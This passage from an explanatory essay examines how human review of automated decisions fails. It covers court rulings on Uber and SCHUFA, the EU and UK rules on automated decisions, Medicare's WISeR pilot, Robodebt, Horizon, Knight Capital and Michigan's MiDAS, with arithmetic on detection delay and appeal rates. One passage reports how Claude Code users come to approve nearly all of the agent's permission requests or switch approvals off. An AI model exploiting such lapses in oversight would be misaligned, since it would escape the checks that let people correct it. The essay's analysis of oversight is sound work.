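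The court rejected this defence. It found that, on the facts, the reviews were "only a symbolic act", in the words of Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that tracks working conditions. The court wanted evidence that the reviews could make a difference. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* notes in particular that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

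A conversation with the driver could have provided contrary evidence. A pattern of cancelled trips that a program flags as fraud might have an innocent explanation, and the driver is the person most likely to know it. Without hearing from the driver, even a careful, unhurried reviewer may have only the program's output to go on.

The ruling also shows what records an organisation needs to keep if it wants to rely on its reviewers. The existence of a risk team did not satisfy the court, but examples of staff changing their minds might have. A log showing that staff opened each file would have been weaker evidence, because people can open everything they need and still miss the error, as some students did in the space-capsule experiment.

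### When the score is the decision

A lender might pass all four questions for its own work even though nobody read an output produced earlier in the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and, in general terms, how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the banks made decisions.

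In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

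In the benefit case, the decision might therefore be the score of 0.91, not the suspension that followed. Even if a caseworker had the final say, a court could reasonably conclude that the score was still the decision if she suspended nearly every claim with a high score. The EDPS paper mentions the term "quasi-automation" for this kind of arrangement. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. The officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

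The ruling leaves open the hard question of how often a bank must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on that score. A bank that refuses 99% of low scorers clearly does, but one that refuses 70% may be exercising judgment or using a second rule. The percentage also can't show whether a lender deferred to the score or checked each case and agreed, because a careful lender who checks everything will agree with a very accurate score most of the time. Telling the two apart requires the other questions, about what the lender looked at and for how long.

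In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new wording would list the conditions under which an organisation may make a solely automated decision, and make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal would make automation easier to justify, but it keeps the word "solely", so the dispute over what counts as human involvement would continue. The original article applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Article 14 of the EU AI Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems.

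Britain went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

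The Act also now lets organisations make most solely automated decisions, provided that they don't rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene. This might reduce nominal review, because a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to employ someone just to approve it. But some incentive remains, because a company that can pass off nominal review as meaningful involvement avoids those duties.

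### A clinician for every denial

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has tried to ensure through its rules that a person reads the AI's output. Its pilot programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began in six states on January 1, 2026. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private technology companies use AI to help review the requests. As Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a human clinician must review every denial.

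On paper, this answers the first question for denials. The rule covers only denials, so a request that the software approves may go through unread. Saving effort there seems reasonable, because a mistaken approval mostly costs Medicare money, while a mistaken denial can keep a patient in pain. But it means that whether a person reads an output can depend on the software's answer, even within one programme.

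It is harder to tell whether the clinicians have the time and freedom to disagree. The companies' pay depends partly on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, puts the companies' share at up to 20% of the savings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. This weakens the incentive to deny requests, but how much depends on how many patients appeal.

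Some of the records are now public. In September 2026 EFF released about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors and hospitals, which it said showed widespread delays and denials of care. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages on October 27 in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. These include letters that the agency running Medicare sent between January and March. According to Hanson, the agency used the letters to confront four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned.

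A backlog is a bad sign for the third question, since a company that is behind has a reason to hurry its clinicians, but it doesn't prove that they rubber-stamp what the AI recommends. Some of the trouble had other causes. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes an online portal in Ohio that didn't fully work for weeks, and a billing mismatch in Arizona that led to doctors being refused payment for procedures that a contractor had authorised. The minutes a clinician spends on each denial, and the share of recommended denials that clinicians turn into approvals, would be better evidence than more complaints.

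### How review disappears without anyone abolishing it

A process can pass all four questions when it starts and fail them two years later, without anyone changing the rules, if its caseload grows. An office with three reviewers who each have five hours a day for reading cases has 900 minutes of reading time a day. If the system produces 90 cases a day, each case gets ten minutes, which is enough to open the file and perhaps make a phone call. At 900 cases a day each gets one minute, and at 45,000 each gets 1.2 seconds.

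Review can stop without anyone deciding that it should. The reviewers find that the system is nearly always right, and they respond as the students in the flight simulation did. They ask for a button that approves fifty cases at once, and someone adds it. A manager sets a daily target based on the fastest reviewer's pace. Eventually somebody notices that the reviewers almost never change anything and proposes removing them. By then they do contribute little, but that is weak evidence of what they would contribute with ten minutes per case.

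Many programmers have gone through a quick version of this with coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask permission before taking actions that could do damage. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the requests users read. They refused some, so at least some of them were reading, but approving requests this often can become a habit.

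Many users stop approving each action an AI agent takes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let every action run without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent probably stop using it before their 750th session.

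The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so this isn't simply complacency. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That may well be a better use of attention for a programmer at the screen, but it works less well when the programmer is away.

Whether an output counts as unread also depends on what the agent is doing. If it edits a program, the user can still read the finished changes before releasing them. But if it deletes a database or sends an email, the action takes effect before the user can read about it. One session with approvals switched off can include both kinds of action.

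## Who over-relies on the system when nobody reads its output

Even when nobody reads a system's output, people can still rely on it too much. They include those who decided that the output didn't need review, those who chose the threshold, and those who handle claimants' complaints. Institutional over-reliance occurs when the people who design, buy, supervise or defend a system trust it more than its record warrants.

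### The argument and its weak points

The case for calling this a form of automation bias has three premises:

1. Automation bias is reliance on an automated system in place of seeking or weighing other information.
2. People decide to remove review, set thresholds, answer complaints and defend results, and information that contradicts the system reaches them while they do so.
3. They often discount this information because they presume that the system is right.

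If all three are true, automation bias can exist without a reader.

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) quotes an early definition of automation bias from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people using a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition requires a cue, but the person doesn't have to be at a screen. A head of department who never opens a file sees only a monthly total of debts raised or claims denied. She can still use that total instead of finding out whether the debts are real, which fits the definition loosely. However, Kazim and Tomlinson think the bias matters most where an official works alongside a partly automated process.

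A more serious objection is that the causes are different. In the laboratory, busy people failed to take in a gauge reading over a few seconds. A department that keeps a policy for four years, through complaints and court cases, is not making that kind of mistake. Even if both fit the definition of automation bias, the experimental results don't necessarily apply to the department. For example, students checked more carefully after seeing one early failure, but that is little reason to expect a minister to do the same.

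Evidence that the system is wrong often reaches the people in charge, but it may reach only people who have no power to act on it. A call-centre worker may hear fifty complaints with the same cause and be unable to change the rule, while the official who could change it gets a report on how many cases the system completed. The fault is then in the reporting line, and warning managers about automation bias wouldn't fix it, because nobody is discounting the evidence.

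The claim that people presume the system is right has the weakest experimental support. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. The researchers attributed the prediction either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, and the civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow it. The researchers linked this to a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality, among other things, to flag benefit claims.

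So officials don't always defer to a computer. But the participants in these studies had not bought the algorithm, promised savings from it or defended it in parliament. An older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Kazim and Tomlinson also describe, may be closer to what happens in institutions. People who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Those who were told why it might err relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. Similarly, an agency that can explain each wrong decision by blaming a claimant who didn't answer a letter may never lose confidence in its system.

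### What people do when they see a specific error

These officials' behaviour may have explanations other than over-reliance. A department that wants to save money would also remove review and resist complaints, whether or not it believed the outputs. The officials' trust might also be reasonable. If an agency sends 20,000 letters a week and 1% are wrong, 200 people a week have a genuine grievance. If newspapers reported fifty of those cases, that wouldn't show that the agency should go back to clerks, who might make more mistakes.

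The best evidence for telling these explanations apart is probably what the people responsible did when somebody showed them a specific error.

| Explanation | Likely response to a specific error |
|---|---|
| Institutional over-reliance | They assume that the complainant is mistaken and cite the system's output as proof |
| Saving money | They correct the case if that is cheaper than arguing, and don't ask how many others there are |
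| Reasonable reliance | They find the cause, estimate how many other cases share it and correct those too |
| Concealment | They understand the error and hide it from people who could stop the system |

People in the same organisation can behave differently, and some responses fit two rows. Reasonable reliance is the easiest to recognise because it leaves a record, such as a count of affected cases. The cause of an error matters more than the number of complaints, because one fault in a fixed rule can cast doubt on thousands of decisions.

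### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview is reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). According to the overview, to calculate debts, the department's computer took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as a total for the year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. It then compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

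Suppose a student earns $13,000 in ten fortnights of summer work, then studies for the other sixteen and claims a benefit. Every figure she and her employer supply is correct, including her declarations of no income while studying. The system divides $13,000 by 26 and calculates that she failed to declare $500 in each of those sixteen fortnights. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, she appears to have been overpaid $200 sixteen times. She is charged a debt of $3,200, plus the scheme's 10% penalty of $320.

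The law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging could be right only for people with steady earnings. The inquiry's expert, in a report described on Austaxpolicy, named students as likely victims because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers used gaps between the two sets of records only to choose which files to review, starting with the largest discrepancies. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt replaced this work with a letter telling the recipient to explain the gap online. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't provide acceptable evidence, the department kept the averaged figure. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 of these letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review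 in a year. It left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Warnings about Robodebt began before the scheme started. The table draws on the overview and other passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law and produce wrong debts | The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change |
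| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so most debts would rest on averaging | The Department of Human Services launched the full scheme without properly evaluating the pilots |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the human services minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
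| January 2017 | A long-serving employee told a journalist about wrong debts | The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments within 15 minutes, none of which addressed them |
| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them | The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible | Officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it |
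| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on this basis alone |

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further settlement of A$475 million that about 125,000 people will share. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the compensation was due to reach victims before the end of 2026. The harm went beyond money, since the inquiry knew of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against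 them.

Contrary information clearly reached people who could have acted on it, but whether they discounted it because they trusted the system is much less clear. The department's handling of the tribunal's rulings looks more like cost-saving or concealment than misplaced trust, because officials who believed in averaging could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal. In January 2017 the department publicly dismissed the employee's claims as incorrect, yet it introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as tacitly confirming that some staff concerns were valid. The inquiry also found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices.

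The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since investigated six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a deputy commissioner found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, and in 2017 the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The other four had not acted corruptly. Deceiving people about a system isn't automation bias, but it can lead them to trust the system more than they should.

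The same investigation also found that two officials who helped to develop Robodebt sincerely thought its automated income averaging was the same in principle as the old manual process. In that process, officers had sometimes averaged a person's income, but only as a last resort, after they had looked for better evidence and failed to find it. The two officials overlooked how much that search mattered. This is perhaps the scheme's best example of institutional over-reliance, because they treated the computer's default figure as equivalent to one that a person had tried to check.

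The two inquiries disagree about how common honest mistakes of this kind were. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal had changed enough to no longer need new legislation. The anti-corruption investigation heard from more than 40 witnesses and concluded that some of the policy officials who had first asked for legislation really had changed their minds. It blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that developed the scheme. It also quoted a judge's remark that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

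The hope of saving money explains the launch well. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the income matching. That motive explains the later years less well, because the department could see by then that it would never reach the promised savings. *Robodebt*, a page by the Greens, a political party, cites the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme had a net cost of $565 million. Officials may have carried on to avoid embarrassment, which would explain their conduct even if they didn't trust the computer.

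Officials deceived the Ombudsman, but his investigation also had another weakness. After examining the rules built into the system, he reported in April 2017 that the scheme raised accurate debts "based on the available information". A program can follow its rules correctly and still record income that a student never earned. Ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

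Robodebt also suggests that an organisation can presume its system is right even if no employee believes it is. The procedure treated the tax data as the main evidence and made the recipient disprove the result. According to a summary of the employee's allegations, staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. An officer who thought a debt was wrong still had to let it stand, so training that officer to trust computers less would not have helped.

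### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British law contained a similar presumption. Horizon was the accounting software behind the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions of sub-postmasters. Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number at over 900, while Kahn and colleagues count 736. The investigators who believed the false shortfalls could be examples of ordinary automation bias, and the managers who defended the software and the lawyers who relied on it in court could be examples of the institutional kind.

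Kahn and colleagues argue that people accepted the unlikely idea that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves rather than doubt the software. Theft is a reasonable first guess when one branch is short of money. When hundreds of branches are short, one faulty program is a much simpler explanation than hundreds of separate thefts, but an investigator who takes one case at a time never has to compare the two. Even an investigator who was 95% sure of theft in each of 736 cases should have expected about 37 of the accused to be innocent.

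The legal rule on computer evidence had changed not long before many of these prosecutions. *The use of computer evidence in court* (Harris, 2025) explains that until 2000, anyone using such evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly or that nobody had misused it. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant can challenge this presumption, but a sub-postmaster would have needed fault reports and technical records to do so, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of them.

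This presumption is very close to the third premise of the argument, but it is a legal rule rather than a psychological tendency. A judge who applied it correctly could help convict an innocent person without being biased.

There are practical reasons for some presumption of this kind. DIGIT notes that fraud cases can involve thousands of digital documents, and that digital evidence is common in cases of rape and other serious sexual offences. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, trials could take much longer. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, regards both the current presumption and the pre-2000 rule as outdated.

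A dispute over Capture, an earlier Post Office program, offers some support for their view. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when the older and stricter rule still applied. If courts find that convictions based on Capture are unsafe, restoring that rule alone would look like a poor safeguard. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that the Post Office was still opposing an appeal over Capture in June 2026, even though an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. This may be institutional over-reliance surviving the Horizon scandal, or it may be ordinary legal caution, since a conviction can also rest on other evidence.

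Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption between January and April that year, including how to define computer evidence and which kinds a new law should cover. After the Starmer government ended in 2026, the ministry's website still listed this as a closed call for evidence with no outcome. This suggests that the ministry had not published a decision and the presumption still applied.

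### People who accept a wrong decision

The person who receives a wrong decision can over-rely on the computer too. Someone who gets a letter demanding $3,200 may pay because she assumes the government system has information she lacks. Robodebt may be evidence of this. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the appeals tribunal, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only one in 2,000 of the unlawful debts.

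The low number of Robodebt appeals doesn't show that people believed the letters. Some never received them, because the department used old addresses for people who had left the welfare system years before. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out, recipients couldn't assess whether a debt was wrong. Challenging one often required payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits.

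Other people appeared to agree with the system when they hadn't. The first letter asked them to confirm the employer's name and their earnings for the period shown, often a whole year. Many did so because the total was right. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread this total evenly across the period and use it to calculate a debt. The department's records would have shown no objection to the incorrect debt, although these people had confirmed only their employer and earnings.

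Some recipients knew that the system was wrong but couldn't see how to resist it. In Senate committee testimony reproduced by Barnoldlaw (2022), one of them described being told that their circumstances had changed when they hadn't, and asked, "How do you fight that?" The Royal Commission concluded that some people paid money they didn't owe because they were not in a position, "practically or psychologically", to disprove the debts. That describes powerlessness at least as much as trust, and we can't separate the two using the refund figures.

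An experiment could separate them better. Researchers could give people the same wrong decision along with the records needed to disprove it, tell half of them that a computer had made it and the other half that an official had, and compare how many objected. Fewer objections to the computer's decision would be evidence of deference to the machine. The Dutch studies used a similar comparison, but they tested people making decisions rather than people affected by them.

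The distinction affects which remedies would work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. These measures would help a recipient who suspects an error but can't find its source. They would do less for someone who has the right payslip but doesn't look for it because she assumes the computer has already checked.

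## Why errors in unread pipelines last, and what appeals reveal

A wrong decision can stand for years if nobody at the agency reads it and the person who receives it doesn't object. Meanwhile, the agency is probably making the same mistake in other people's cases.

### How a fault keeps going

People who review files make scattered mistakes. At one American insurer, a reviewer overlooked an approval already in the file and refused to pay $336 for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. The clinic sent a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid. The same reviewer might well have noticed the approval on another day.

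A fault in a program affects every case that meets the conditions triggering it. Another insurer's software was supposed to send claims from providers with several tax numbers to an employee, who would choose the right number. Because of a programming error, the claims never reached the employee and the software chose the number itself. It chose the wrong one for a physical therapy claim, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network and the insurer refused to pay the $108. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, describes both cases. The second insurer discovered its error only because the inspectors had drawn that claim at random and asked for the file. It then told them that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

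The failure was silent because the program kept producing complete, plausible decisions, whereas a crash would have drawn attention by stopping the output. Insurers refuse out-of-network claims every day, and this denial would have been correct if the tax number had been right. The insurer had people assigned to check these claims, and its managers had no obvious reason to suspect that nothing was reaching the reviewers.

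Official statistics can also hide errors. US states now have to pay a share of food assistance costs that depends on their payment error rate. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count as a payment error. A state could turn away thousands of eligible families by mistake and still report a low error rate. Michigan has begun using an AI tool to check every case for errors before paying benefits, although it says staff still make the decisions. The cost-sharing rule gives the state much more reason to look for overpayments than for wrongful rejections.

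A wrong output also becomes harder to question once other organisations rely on it. In 2017 Carmelita Colvin, who had just completed a degree in criminal justice, applied for a job with a county sheriff's office in Michigan. The office turned her down because of an unemployment fraud charge and the resulting debt. A computer had produced the charge three years earlier, and a judge dismissed it three years later, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The sheriff's office was relying on an official record, as employers normally do, and had no easy way of knowing that nobody had investigated her.

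### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

When a fault produces a warning, the warning helps only if somebody has the job of acting on it. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the fault responsible. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

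In late July 2012 Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The program ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one when copying the new code. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused Power Peg's setting to switch on the new function, so on the eighth server it switched on Power Peg instead. Power Peg also no longer stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, because Knight had moved the code that made it stop in 2005 and hadn't tested the function afterwards.

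At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error it labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

It isn't clear that anyone at Knight had a duty to read the emails, so leaving them unread may not have been automation complacency. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. An employee who glanced at "Power Peg disabled" could have taken it for good news, because for nine years Knight had meant Power Peg to be off. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the disaster by making the emails part of its monitoring, or by having a second technician check the update.

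Once the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight hadn't connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could stop the orders. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the program that was still sending trades.

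Knight's technicians then tried to fix the program while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### How many wrong decisions build up

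A simple formula gives the number of wrong decisions that a system makes before anyone finds out:

wrong decisions = volume per day × error rate × detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the first wrong output and the moment someone responsible learns of it. If a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and 0.5% of them are wrong, it makes 5,000 wrong decisions a year, or nearly 14 a day. If somebody discovers the problem after six months, the system will have made 2,500 wrong decisions.

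The formula assumes that the volume and the error rate stay constant, although a bad update can raise the error rate overnight. It also counts only the errors made before discovery. At Knight, senior staff saw that something was wrong soon after the market opened, and most of the damage happened before they could stop it. In a case like that, the delay must also include the time between discovery and shutdown.

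Halving the detection delay prevents as many wrong decisions as halving the error rate. Organisations tend to put more effort into the error rate, perhaps because they can measure it before launch. Suppose an agency that makes a million decisions a year replaces a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time with one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. If the agency took six months to notice the old system's errors but takes five years to notice the new one's, the old system will have made 2,500 wrong decisions before discovery and the new one 5,000.

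That could easily happen if the agency relies on complaints. Suppose one in 100 people who receive a wrong decision complains, and the agency investigates after 25 complaints. It will then investigate after about 2,500 wrong decisions, whatever the error rate. With an error rate of 0.5%, this takes six months, and with 0.1% it takes two and a half years. The more accurate system is still better because it harms fewer people each year, but it harms about as many before the agency investigates, and the first of them wait much longer for a correction. An agency can avoid this by regularly checking a random sample of its decisions instead of waiting for complaints.

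### Michigan's MiDAS

The charge against Carmelita Colvin came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in October 2013 to detect fraud. Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims.

MiDAS searched six years of claimant and employer records and flagged people whose records didn't match. It sent each of them a questionnaire through the agency's website and gave them ten days to answer. It then informed them by letter that they had committed fraud. If they didn't appeal within 30 days, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 went through all these steps without human review.

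The agency had not published the program's rules when Undark investigated, so the best account of them comes from court documents and lawyers for the people accused. One rule averaged income, as Robodebt did. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before he lost his job at the start of February, and the agency claimed he had earned $723.62 every week of the quarter.

Under another rule, the system accepted the employer's account whenever it differed from the claimant's, and treated the difference as deliberate fraud. Colvin's employer, a cleaning company, had reported that she quit, but Colvin said the company had suspended her and never called her back. The letter she received in 2014 demanded more than $13,000. Her former employer finally testified in late 2019 and acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An investigator could probably have found that out in 2014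 with a phone call.

Many people didn't know the agency had accused them. Most claimants looked at their online accounts only while they were receiving benefits, and many had moved by the time the letters went out. Those who did find out had trouble reaching anyone. In one month of 2014 that Michigan's auditor general examined, about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls made to the agency during business hours went unanswered. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of his case when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. When he finally got through, an employee told him he had missed the deadline to appeal. A judge later dismissed the charge, but by then Russell had declared bankruptcy.

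The errors could have looked like success to state officials. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund receiving the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. An official who saw only that growth couldn't have told whether the state was catching more fraud or making more false accusations.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after about 22 months. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) announced a settlement that made the change binding. Existing cases took much longer to resolve. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January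 2024, more than a decade after MiDAS began.

### What Michigan found when people read the cases

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its fraud findings under pressure from a member of Congress and the courts. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They are unusually valuable because they cover people who never appealed, whose cases normally stay closed. The total number of reversals comes from SBAM, a Michigan business association.

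| How the agency originally decided the case | Findings never appealed | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 findings) |

The error rate was roughly half as high in cases that went to investigators. The investigators may have helped, but the agency didn't refer cases to them at random, and those it referred might have been stronger or weaker to begin with.

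The investigators had also worked with some of the same bad data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on the reversals about halfway through its review of cases with some staff involvement. It attributes 72% of them to the agency having originally averaged a quarter's wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed as a way of showing that someone had worked in a particular week.

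A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were slow to help, so some of those claimants may have worked in the weeks in question. In most reversals across the whole review, the claimant had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

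The 85% figure for people MiDAS accused on its own therefore does not measure how many had been entitled to their money. But the finding of intent mattered a great deal because it added a penalty of four times the overpayment. A claimant overpaid $1,000 through an honest mistake owed the state $1,000, but with a fraud finding she owed $5,000 plus interest.

Most people quote 93% for MiDAS, not 85%. The 93% comes from the first batch of cases, which the computer had decided alone and the agency reviewed in 2016. According to the Associated Press (2017), the agency had by then reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 20,965 of them. If all of these are among the 40,195 cases in the table, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768 to reach 85% overall. This is an estimate, because the agency's count of the cases changed during the review. Both figures are probably right for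 the cases they cover, but Carr and others give 93% as the error rate of the whole system, and 85% is the better figure for that.

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, or about 7% of the total. More people than that had tried to appeal. FOX 17 (2015), a local television station, reported that the agency took back about 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge so its own staff could review them. By September 2015, staff had reviewed 7,328 of these and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8%. Even with all 8,500 included, people appealed fewer than one in five of the findings.

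### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

A low number of appeals doesn't show that an agency's decisions are usually right. In Michigan, people left tens of thousands of findings unchallenged that the agency itself later reversed. To appeal, a person has to learn of the decision, suspect that it is wrong, find the evidence and meet the deadline, and many of the people accused by MiDAS didn't learn of the decision. The number of appeals therefore depends on the quality of the agency's letters and phone service as well as its decisions, and it could fall if the agency stopped answering its phones, even if the decisions were no better.

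Critics of an agency can make the opposite mistake and treat its reversal rate, the share of re-examined decisions that were changed, as the error rate for all its decisions. People choose which decisions to appeal, and those with a good case are much more likely to do so. A 75% success rate on appeal therefore doesn't mean that 75% of all decisions were wrong.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong. Patients appeal 30% of the wrong denials (39) and 1.5% of the 870 correct ones (about 13). If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 39 of the 52, or 75%. Yet only 13% of all the denials were wrong, and 91 of the 130 wrong ones still stand.

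Now suppose the insurer makes its letters so confusing that patients appeal only 3% of the wrong denials, while the number of appeals against correct denials stays the same. About four appeals succeed and 13 fail, so the reversal rate drops to roughly 23%. The insurer appears to have improved greatly, although it has made the same 130 mistakes.

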